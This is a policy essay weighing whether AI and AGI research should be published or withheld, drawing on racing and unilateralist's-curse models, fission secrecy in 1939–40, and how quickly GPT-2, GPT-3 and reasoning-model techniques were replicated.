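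Some people in the field would share nearly all ideas about AI only with trusted alignment researchers. They argue that capabilities research has far more people and money than alignment research, so a public idea will mostly help capabilities. This is a serious argument, but the same imbalance can support publication. If thousands of capability researchers are likely to find an idea soon anyway, withholding it gains little time, while alignment researchers outside the trusted circle may have no other way to get it. Interpretability findings differ a lot in this respect, so Hobbhahn and Chan's approach seems more sensible than a rule for the whole field. Its weakness is that the researchers sorting the papers must predict uses like H3.

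### What companies withhold now

The largest AI companies now publish some things and withhold others, but they seldom follow a public rule. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) set the pattern. It described the model's test results and safety work but gave no details of its size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Partnership on AI had warned two years earlier that it is difficult to distinguish legitimate caution from an effort to protect valuable intellectual property, and OpenAI's explanation gives readers no way to do so.

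Commercial reasons seem to have been important at Google DeepMind. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, citing current and former staff, that the laboratory had made it harder to publish and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to one employee, it had also stopped research that made Google's Gemini model look less capable or less safe than its rivals. If that is right, the laboratory used the same process to withhold both techniques that a careless builder might use and the findings that critics would most want to see. Safety concerns might justify the embargo, but they would rarely justify suppressing evidence that a model is unsafe.

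The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies on what they disclose about their main models, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people used their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index changed some of its questions and added companies since 2024, so the fall isn't an exact measure of how companies' behaviour changed. The difference between companies is more informative, because it suggests that a developer can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM may have less to lose than a company at the frontier.

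In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the system that produced it, so publishing the manuscripts but not the model lets other people use and criticise the results without learning how to build the model. This fits Krakovna's approach fairly well. But the manuscripts also show what the model can do, which by Bostrom's reasoning may encourage competitors to build something similar. And readers can't tell from checking the proofs whether the model is safe.

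Commercial secrecy and a safety rule overlap most on architecture and training methods, which a company wants to keep from rivals and a cautious laboratory wants to keep from careless builders. Under a safety rule, a laboratory would normally disclose dangerous failures, at least to people who can fix them, and be open about its goals and governance. A company may prefer to hide anything embarrassing, including where it got its training data. It also has reasons to publish things that a strict safety rule would withhold. For example, a company looking for investors wants them to hear about its latest breakthrough, whereas Conjecture's policy would have hidden even an interest in a promising technique.

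Commercial secrecy and safety secrecy should also end at different times. A company can publish a technique once its rivals have it, because keeping it secret no longer makes money. A safety rule might also allow publication then, if those rivals include every group that would misuse the technique. But if only two other careful laboratories have it, the commercial reason for secrecy has mostly gone and the safety reason remains. Conversely, a company may keep a harmless technique secret for years because it makes a product cheaper to run.

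Companies could make their reasons for withholding information easier to judge. Partnership on AI suggested that authors report any edits their employer made to a paper, though it hadn't worked out how to enforce this. A laboratory could also say whether it left out each thing for safety, competition or privacy, and let outside evaluators check these reasons. It couldn't always do this in public, because naming a withheld training method could be an attention hazard.

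## Does a published design help careless builders more than it helps critics?

People who publish an AGI's code want others to inspect it, but anyone who can inspect the code can also try to run it. In an online argument about open-source AGI, an opponent said that a project that keeps a nearly finished system private decides once whether the safety measures are good enough to launch it. After the project shares the code, the opponent argued, every group with a copy decides separately, perhaps after changing the system's goals to suit itself, and the hastiest group launches first. The opponent wanted trustworthy people to study the code, but only somewhere they couldn't take a copy with them.

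The effect of adding builders is easy to calculate. Suppose each of n builders has an independent probability p of wrongly launching a dangerous system. The probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of builders | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 22% |

For ten open builders together to be as safe as one closed builder with a 5% chance of a wrong launch, public criticism would have to cut each builder's chance to about 0.5%, or to about 0.1% if there were fifty builders. These figures are invented, like those in the similar calculation about Goertzel's open AGI, and the comparison depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

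### What the calculation assumes

Comparing one builder with ten assumes that a project with a private design has no rivals. Suppose five groups are already building AGIs in secret, each with a 5% chance of a wrong launch. The chance of at least one wrong launch is then 23%. If one group publishes a better design, ten groups use it, and criticism halves each group's chance of a wrong launch to 2.5%, the overall chance is 22%. To keep the overall chance from rising, criticism has to reduce each group's chance roughly in proportion to the growth in the number of builders, so publication is easier to justify when many groups are close to success anyway.

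Builders who use the same design will also share many of its errors. Suppose there is a probability c that the design has a flaw that all of them miss, and a further probability a that each makes a fatal mistake of its own. The chance of at least one wrong launch becomes

1 − (1 − c)(1 − a)ⁿ

With c = 4% and a = 1%, a single builder has about the same 5% chance of a wrong launch as before. The chance of at least one wrong launch is now 13% instead of 40% with ten builders, and 42% instead of 92% with fifty. This large improvement helps the case for openness less than it seems to, because critics who read a published design mostly find flaws in the design itself. They can't see what a particular group changes afterwards, or stop it from skipping tests. Even if critics removed the shared flaw entirely, ten builders would still have a 10% chance of at least one wrong launch, twice the original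 risk from one builder.

A secret builder might also be much more likely to launch a wrong design than an open one, as Hibbard and Kantrowitz would expect. A secret builder with a 40% chance of a wrong launch would be as dangerous as ten independent open builders with a 5% chance each. Nobody has measured either probability.

Finally, the calculation treats any wrong launch as irreparable. A defender of open source in the same online argument disputed this. If other people run software that harms you, the defender reasoned, you can anticipate their attacks better with good software of your own, whereas you have no such protection if the only copy is on somebody else's server. The opponent replied that openness would prevent a takeover only under four conditions, and gave each a probability:

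- AGI never improves itself in a sudden leap (0.4)
- nobody manages to combine the shared code with secret improvements (0.2)
- competing AIs stay in balance throughout their development (0.05)
- a builder can't gain power by making an AI's goals less stable (0.5)

If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.2%. The opponent gave no evidence for these numbers, and requiring all four is a strict test. Openness only has to be safer than secrecy, and secrecy also depends on several things going right.

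### When the most optimistic group decides

A group can be wrong to launch an AGI without being selfish or lazy. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered several agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each agent estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is actually harmful, it will still happen if just one agent overestimates its value by enough. They called this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

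In their model, the action has a true value V, and each agent's estimate is V plus a random error. If F(d) is the probability that an error is no greater than d, an agent wrongly approves of a harmful action with probability

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the formula for n builders gives the chance that somebody acts. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One agent then has a 16% chance of acting wrongly, and four agents have about a 50% chance that at least one of them will. The average estimate is perfectly accurate, but the highest estimate determines what happens.

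The unilateralist's curse can affect an AGI design twice. Several groups may have discovered the same technique, and the one that thinks most favourably of publishing then decides for all of them. Once the technique is public, the builder that thinks most favourably of launching decides for everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example of the decision to publish. Four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each had kept quiet, but *The Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and printed it because its staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

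Agents can escape the curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Suppose the value of an action is uncertain, with a mean of zero and the same spread as the errors in the agents' estimates. An agent acting alone should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. If two agents could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, about 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* criticises people who treat the curse as a problem for all agents, even those who allow for it properly. But to adjust, an AGI builder has to know roughly how many others could launch, which is hard when projects are secret, and a careless builder may not adjust even if it knows.

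Other remedies require cooperation. Agents can pool their information, unless they disagree about whether to share it. They can also hold a majority vote, or act only if they think most of the others would approve. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act can be biased, because people who thought an action was dangerous may never have acquired the ability to take it. A vote among AGI companies would have this bias, since it would exclude everyone who had declined to build AGI.

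The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something useful. Conjecture's policy let any member of a project veto publication, which protects against one overconfident author but makes mistaken secrecy more likely. If ten members each have an independent 5% chance of blocking a harmless paper, the paper has about a 40% chance of staying secret.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour conformity. Mavericks have often made progress that most of their contemporaries would have opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones, and that the curse may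 have helped past societies only because people were otherwise too deferential. The historical record is probably better evidence about publishing an AGI design than about launching an AGI, because people can dispute a leaked document but may have no chance to correct a mistake after a launch.

### Racing with more or less information

So far p has been a fixed number, but builders choose how careful to be, and they may choose differently when they have more competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability affects who finishes first more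 than skipping precautions does.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For each of three conditions, Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

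**Nobody knows any team's capability, including its own.** A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this is more than 1.

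When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. A team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

When every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it is ahead of the second team by Δ, it sets its level of precaution at s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

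Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity and more teams usually make a disaster more likely, and the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Teams knowing everyone's capabilities is usually more dangerous than each team knowing only its own, but it can be safer if skill matters little and enmity is low. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close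 to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. That description is less convincing now that companies publish test results with their new models.

In this model, "information" means knowledge of capabilities, so the results don't show that publishing techniques is dangerous. Publishing a technique would change other parts of the model, since it could increase the number of teams and narrow the leader's advantage. Suppose that everyone's capability is public, enmity (e) is 1 and the leader is ahead by 1, so it takes full precautions. If publication cuts the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 80%. But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing technologies or discoveries could build trust. If publication also reduced enmity to 0.2, the leader would take full precautions again.

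The model also leaves out critics. In it, a team can become safer only by giving up some speed, and no outsider ever finds a fix that makes a system safer without slowing the team down. We can use it to study how publication might make builders more careless, but not how publication might help critics.

### Which flaws people can fix

Criticism is useful only if someone can fix the problems critics find. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compared how much AI research helps people who want to misuse it with how much it helps people who want to stop them. They were responding partly to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay releasing the larger versions of GPT-2. Critics of the delay had borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they publish it.

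Those arguments work well for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers install it automatically. Physical systems are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Social habits can be even harder to change. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no patch can remove and most people would not want to give up.

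Detection doesn't always solve the problem either. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a system to detect its output. When they filtered out the articles the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They count only the effect on misuse, so a paper that increases misuse could still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

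They also ask who gains from a given publication. People who would have discovered the same thing anyway gain little, and so do people who can't use it. The people most affected are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new insight matters most to strong groups that had just missed it, code matters most to less skilled groups, and weights matter most to groups that can't afford to train a model. A hurried AGI start-up with good engineers and no original ideas would clearly be in the zone for a published design.

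Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defence that publishing is acceptable because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, so that each group can't use the others as an excuse. But a single laboratory can't make that decision for the field, and if a rival really will publish next month, a laboratory that withholds its work delays the information's release by only a month.

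Most of their analysis concerns deliberate attacks, but they briefly extend it to accidents. Harm caused by a negligent user may stem from a defect in the technology, which researchers can fix before or after publishing it. This is encouraging for AGI, because a flaw in a design may be easier to correct than a social habit. But it is hard to get the correction to the people who need it. A software company can send its customers an update, but a project that has published an AGI design can't update the copies that other groups have already modified. Careless builders might accept a fix with no drawbacks, but they are likely to ignore one that slows their system, so the critics' work would help careful builders most.

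### Does open code get better review?

Goertzel and Pitt relied on Linus's law to argue that open projects get better criticism. The legal scholar Peter Swire made a more careful version of this argument, which Shevlane and Dafoe summarise. He argued that publishing software helps defenders more than hackers because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers who learn of a flaw will fix it. Armies, by contrast, don't publish the locations of their landmines, because outsiders could teach them very little in return.

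This is a good argument for publishing ordinary software, but it doesn't show how many flaws reviewers find. Public code can go largely unread. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption program used by much of the web, for about two years before researchers announced it in 2014. One bug doesn't show whether closed programs do better. Comparing the two is difficult because outsiders can't inspect closed code, and nobody can count the undiscovered flaws in either kind.

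An AGI project would probably attract more reviewers than an encryption library, but they would have less time to find the most important flaws. The record of ordinary software mostly concerns bugs that could be fixed after release. People find many of these by using a program, and its makers fix them in the next version. If an AGI has a flaw that appears only after launch and can't be corrected then, reviewers have to find it before launch, from the design or from tests on weaker versions.

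The opponent in the online argument also objected that open-source projects may treat their users well because organisations that intend to exploit people don't publish their code. If so, the good behaviour of existing open projects is weak evidence of what would happen if every AGI project published its design.

### From a paper to a working system

Goertzel and Pitt were also reassured that terrorist groups rarely turn public knowledge into working systems. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a useful test because it had money, laboratories and trained scientists. It made the nerve gas sarin and killed thirteen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin apparently hurt nobody. This partly supports Goertzel and Pitt, because even a well-funded group found the work hard, though it did succeed with sarin.

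Their observation fits AI less well when developers release a working system. According to AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), users made "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama models shortly after each release. The training process that adds safeguards to a model can also remove them. These users could modify an existing language model instead of building one.

Someone who starts from a paper has much more to do. Much of the missing skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and don't write down. An engineer may know, for example, which settings to try first or which strange result is probably a bug. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, compared AGI algorithms and parameters to the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, expecting readers to agree that nobody should publish it. A commenter on *Yoshua Bengio: Reasoning through arguments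 against taking AI safety seriously* replied that the US National Institutes of Health already publishes the smallpox genome. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but making a virus from its genome still takes equipment and laboratory skill, and publishing a design is less risky when it is difficult to build.

Replicating an AI model isn't always difficult. Two computer science master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the larger models. They did it to show that a malicious group could do the same, although their training may have prepared them better than most such groups.

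AI agents could supply some of the skill that careless builders lack. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate twenty papers from a leading machine-learning conference by writing the code from scratch and running the experiments. The marking scheme, which the papers' authors helped to write, divided the work into 8,316 small tasks. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. On a subset of the papers, the agents did not outperform people with machine-learning PhDs.

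That score is a year and a half old, and models have improved a great deal since. A careless builder with a published design mainly needs help with the engineering, because the design already specifies what to build. Goertzel and Pitt's protection came from a shortage of engineering skill, so it probably weakens as agents improve.

Critics can use the same agents to search a design for flaws or to build and test a small version. We don't yet know which side gains more. Builders may have the easier task because they can see whether a program runs and performs well, while critics need to know whether it will stay safe in untested situations.

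Writing the code is also only part of replication. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark that tests whether an agent has written the right code without running it. The agents had only an hour, partly because agents in earlier tests had improved little after that. An agent could get a perfect score without showing that its code reproduces the original paper's results, since checking that requires paying for the computing to run it.

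### The computing a builder still needs

The cost of computing limits how many builders can use a published design, which limits n in the original formula. By Scher and colleagues' figures for H100 chips, a design that needed 10²⁶ operations would take 3,200 chips a year to run, and the chips would cost about $100 million. Many companies and governments could afford this, but a student group could not.

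Critics can read a system's design without training the system. A design that is easy to check but expensive to build therefore helps critics more than careless builders, at least for a while. Publishing weights has nearly the opposite effect, because the developer has already paid for the training, which AI Frontiers calls "extraordinarily expensive" for a giant model.

A published design may become cheaper to build. If better algorithms kept cutting the computing needed by two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and colleagues used, the imagined design would need only about 40 chips after four years, at a cost of about $1.2 million. A group that publishes today therefore has to consider the builders who will be able to afford its design later, including some that don't exist yet.

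## How long does a withheld technique stay secret?

Those later builders can use a withheld technique too, if they get hold of it. A group that withholds a technique gains lead time, which can end in several ways:

- Another group discovers the technique independently, which no amount of security can prevent.
- An employee who knows it changes jobs.
- Somebody leaks or steals it, perhaps along with the code and settings that make it work.
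- Outsiders infer it from a product's behaviour. If a model takes longer over harder questions and answers them better, it is probably doing extra computing before it replies.
- Rivals find out only that something works, and look harder for the method.

The leakage in Bostrom's argument about military leads combines several of these routes, and a company can slow some far more than others. For example, it can protect its code more easily than it can stop another laboratory from having the same idea. It may not find out that its lead has ended, because a rival that rediscovers the technique has the same reasons to keep it secret.

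A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a developer's finished model, a method called distillation. This copies some of the finished model's abilities without showing the rival how the developer produced them, so the developer can lose its advantage while its technique stays secret.

### How soon another group rediscovers it

Suppose twelve other groups are looking for the technique. Each would take 36 months on average to find it, and they work independently at a constant rate. Each group then has roughly a 1 in 36 chance of success in any given month, so together they make 12/36 of a discovery a month, and the first success comes after 3 months on average. For n groups that would each take T months:

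average wait for the first rediscovery = T/n

chance that nobody has rediscovered it after t months = e^(−nt/T)

In this example there is a 14% chance that nobody has found the technique after six months, and a 2% chance after a year.

The other groups may still wait a long time. On average, the second group finds the technique after about 6 months, the sixth after nearly two years and the last after more than nine years. Withholding therefore delays most groups a great deal if every group that finds the technique keeps it private. But if three of the twelve would publish it as soon as they found it, everyone has it after 12 months on average. This is the unilateralist's curse again, because the least secretive groups determine how long the technique stays secret.

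A shortage of computing power can make the lead much longer. If only three of the twelve groups have enough to run the necessary experiments, the first rediscovery takes 12 months on average, and if only one does, it takes 36. This applies only if finding the technique takes a lot of computing. If a group can find it in small experiments and needs a large cluster only to build the full system, the shortage won't delay rediscovery, but most of the groups won't be able to use the technique yet.

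Announcing a success can greatly shorten the lead. If knowing the technique exists cuts each group's average search from 36 months to 12, the first of the twelve groups succeeds after one month on average instead of three.

The calculation assumes that a group is equally likely to succeed in any month. In practice, every group may be waiting for the same missing piece, and several may finish almost together once somebody publishes it. Groups can also share a mistake, and then adding more groups helps very little. If there is an even chance that a shared mistake makes all twelve groups ten times slower, the average wait for the first rediscovery rises from 3 months to 16.5. Physicists ran into both problems when they tried to keep nuclear fission secret.

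### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which particles released by one nucleus break up others. When he heard in January 1939 that neutrons could split uranium, he immediately wanted to keep further work secret. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was more conservative to assume it would happen.

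On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. According to his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if splitting uranium turned out to release neutrons. But he told Joliot to expect a cable if anyone agreed on such a step. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that neutrons were released.

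Fermi and Szilard had made the same discovery independently and had just sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. German troops had occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia the day before. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay printing. At the end of March, Szilard's friends proposed a wider arrangement. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would hold them back while cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts.

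A group in Washington promised to cooperate with the plan, as did Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft in Britain. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to try. Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski refused in early April. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team expected someone else to publish first, which might cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

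The French cabled that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. This was a misunderstanding, as that group had seen a different kind of neutron, released in the seconds after fission and in numbers too small to sustain a chain reaction. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the American government's official account, instead attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter that one American sent to the *Physical Review* before everybody had joined the agreement. Weart's version is probably more reliable, because he could quote the cables. In both versions, Joliot refused partly because he thought the Americans had already broken the silence.

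The first attempt at secrecy had lasted only a few weeks. The Columbia physicists released their papers, and on 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, which began to support research. Soviet scientists may have done the same.

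The second attempt at secrecy went better. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but kept it secret when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked. In May Louis Turner at Princeton agreed to delay a paper that pointed towards plutonium, but in June two physicists in Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they hadn't seen its connection with fission.

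Gregory Breit then organised a committee to review fission papers before publication. He wrote to the journal editors and offered authors eventual publication with the original date, so they would still get credit. The system was voluntary, and Smyth writes that it was "very successful in preventing publication" and nominally still in force in June 1945. France was falling to Germany when Breit set it up, and Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Most American physicists later joined war work, which left the committee with hardly any papers to review.

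Some withheld results stayed secret much longer than others. Between June 1939 and February 1940, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a reactor was possible with a suitable moderator, though none of them published it. The finding that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to serve as a moderator stayed secret much longer. German physicists measured carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Soviet physicists at first neglected carbon too, while the French and then the British preferred deuterium. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can know how the Germans would have used it, but keeping it secret was clearly much more valuable because rivals were making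 the same mistake of passing over carbon.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked for recent articles on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that these countries must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to the Linda Hall Library. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, though the story is often told as proof that secrecy backfires. Flyorov had also helped write a plan in 1940 for using fission, so he learned from the missing articles what other countries were doing but little about the physics.

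Breit's system would be hard to copy in AI research. In 1940 nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor's office, while an AI researcher today can put a paper online without anyone's approval. A company can control what its own staff publish, but not what its rivals publish.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, which it had trained in four sizes. OpenAI published a paper and the weights of the smallest model. It withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text. It released the second-smallest model in May, the third in August and the largest in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

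Outsiders were faster. In June, Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a copy of the largest model. He decided not to release it after people in the field talked to him, and it turned out to be weaker than the original. On 22 August, the two Brown University students released their own version, which performed about as well as GPT-2 on several tests. They had adapted the public code for Grover, the fake-news model, and assembled a collection of web pages similar to the one used to train GPT-2. They estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in rented computing.

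OpenAI's largest model was unavailable to outsiders for about six months, but the technique was not secret. OpenAI's paper explained it well enough for two students to follow. The students lacked only a finished model, which they could make fairly cheaply.

GPT-3 took longer to replicate. OpenAI published a detailed paper about it in May 2020 but didn't release the weights. Ben Cottier studied nine models like GPT-3 for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). He found that DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, within 7 months. Nobody completed a successful, explicit replication or released a model as good as GPT-3 for 23 months, until Meta did both with OPT-175B in May 2022.

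OpenAI was ahead of its strongest competitor for only 7 months, and outsiders didn't know this lead had ended, because DeepMind kept Gopher private for another year. But a university or start-up that wanted to download a model as good as GPT-3 had to wait almost two years.

Cottier (2022) writes in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* that computing power was the main obstacle to obtaining a model like GPT-3, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the necessary expertise. Before OPT-175B was released, most groups that obtained such a model did so through incremental research, making small changes to existing methods. Afterwards, groups could use a replica that someone else had published. In *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (2022), he adds that the cost of replication fell significantly in two years, as chips gave more computing for the money and people published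 more information and software. Even so, only well-funded companies, or collaborations between companies, universities and governments, had built models like GPT-3.

Most of GPT-3's technique was public, though its weights were secret, so the 23 months mainly show how long it takes to pay for and carry out an expensive project from a good description. A group that also had to rediscover the technique would presumably have needed longer. The delay supports the simple calculation's prediction that a secret lasts longer when few groups have the computing power to look for it. It also suggests that withholding a technique makes the least difference when its cost already keeps other people out.

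### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

The best recent case of a withheld technique is the method for training reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The company said it used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It also showed that the model did better with more training and with more time to work on each answer.

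OpenAI didn't explain how it rewarded the model or what data it used. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason, so rivals couldn't simply collect the full reasoning and train on it. But rivals now knew that the approach worked, roughly what kind of training it involved, and that more computing power would improve the results.

Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* calls the first really capable open reasoning model. DeepSeek published the model's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. The central experiment was simple. DeepSeek gave an ordinary language model problems with answers that a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned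 to write longer chains of reasoning without examples to imitate. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages. It started with several thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate a larger set of good answers, trained on those, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The paper also described two approaches that had worked poorly for DeepSeek, rewarding individual reasoning steps and searching systematically through possible steps, so other groups could avoid months of work on them. Within days of the release, Berkeley researchers reported a similar effect in a small model that played a number game, using less than $30 of computing.

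Four months is only a rough estimate of how long OpenAI's technique stayed secret. OpenAI had the method for an unknown length of time before it released o1-preview. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. It had published the form of reinforcement learning it used for R1 in February 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1, so it may already have been close to the method. OpenAI has never published its method, so nobody outside the company can say how much of it DeepSeek rediscovered and how much it replaced with something else.

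Evidence about distillation and theft is weak. Developers have accused competitors of distilling their models, but outsiders can rarely check, and a company whose model resembles a rival's may only have trained on web pages that contain the rival's output. Theft is even harder to study, since a successful thief has no reason to announce it and the victim may not know. A technique that appears at a second company after four months could have arrived through distillation, theft or independent discovery. The route matters to a laboratory deciding how to protect its work, because better security would stop theft but not independent discovery.

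### How far behind open models are

Researchers have more carefully measured a related lag, the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), by its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, uses this index to measure the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They took the best open model available that day and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It rises to six if an open model must score strictly higher than the closed one to count as having caught up.

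Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar comparison of hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026). It used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that a model had to attack by itself over many steps.

| Test | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, January 2023 to October 2025 | Best available | 3 months |
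| Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | Best available | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, 2026 | Best available | About 7 months |
| AISI's internal cyber tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI's simulated corporate network, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

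The lag grew slightly on Epoch AI's index and shrank on AISI's cyber tests, but the two measured different skills over different periods, and AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities.

The true gap may be larger than these figures, because closed laboratories keep some of their most capable models unreleased. Developers of open models also seem to tune them more closely to public tests than closed laboratories do, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because the companies that host open models for private tests sometimes run them badly.

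AISI also cautioned against using its figures to predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The next test gave some reason for that caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws but far behind the leading American models. The article suggests distillation might explain this. That would make sense if distillation copies common skills well and rare ones badly, but the test can't show how Moonshot trained the model.

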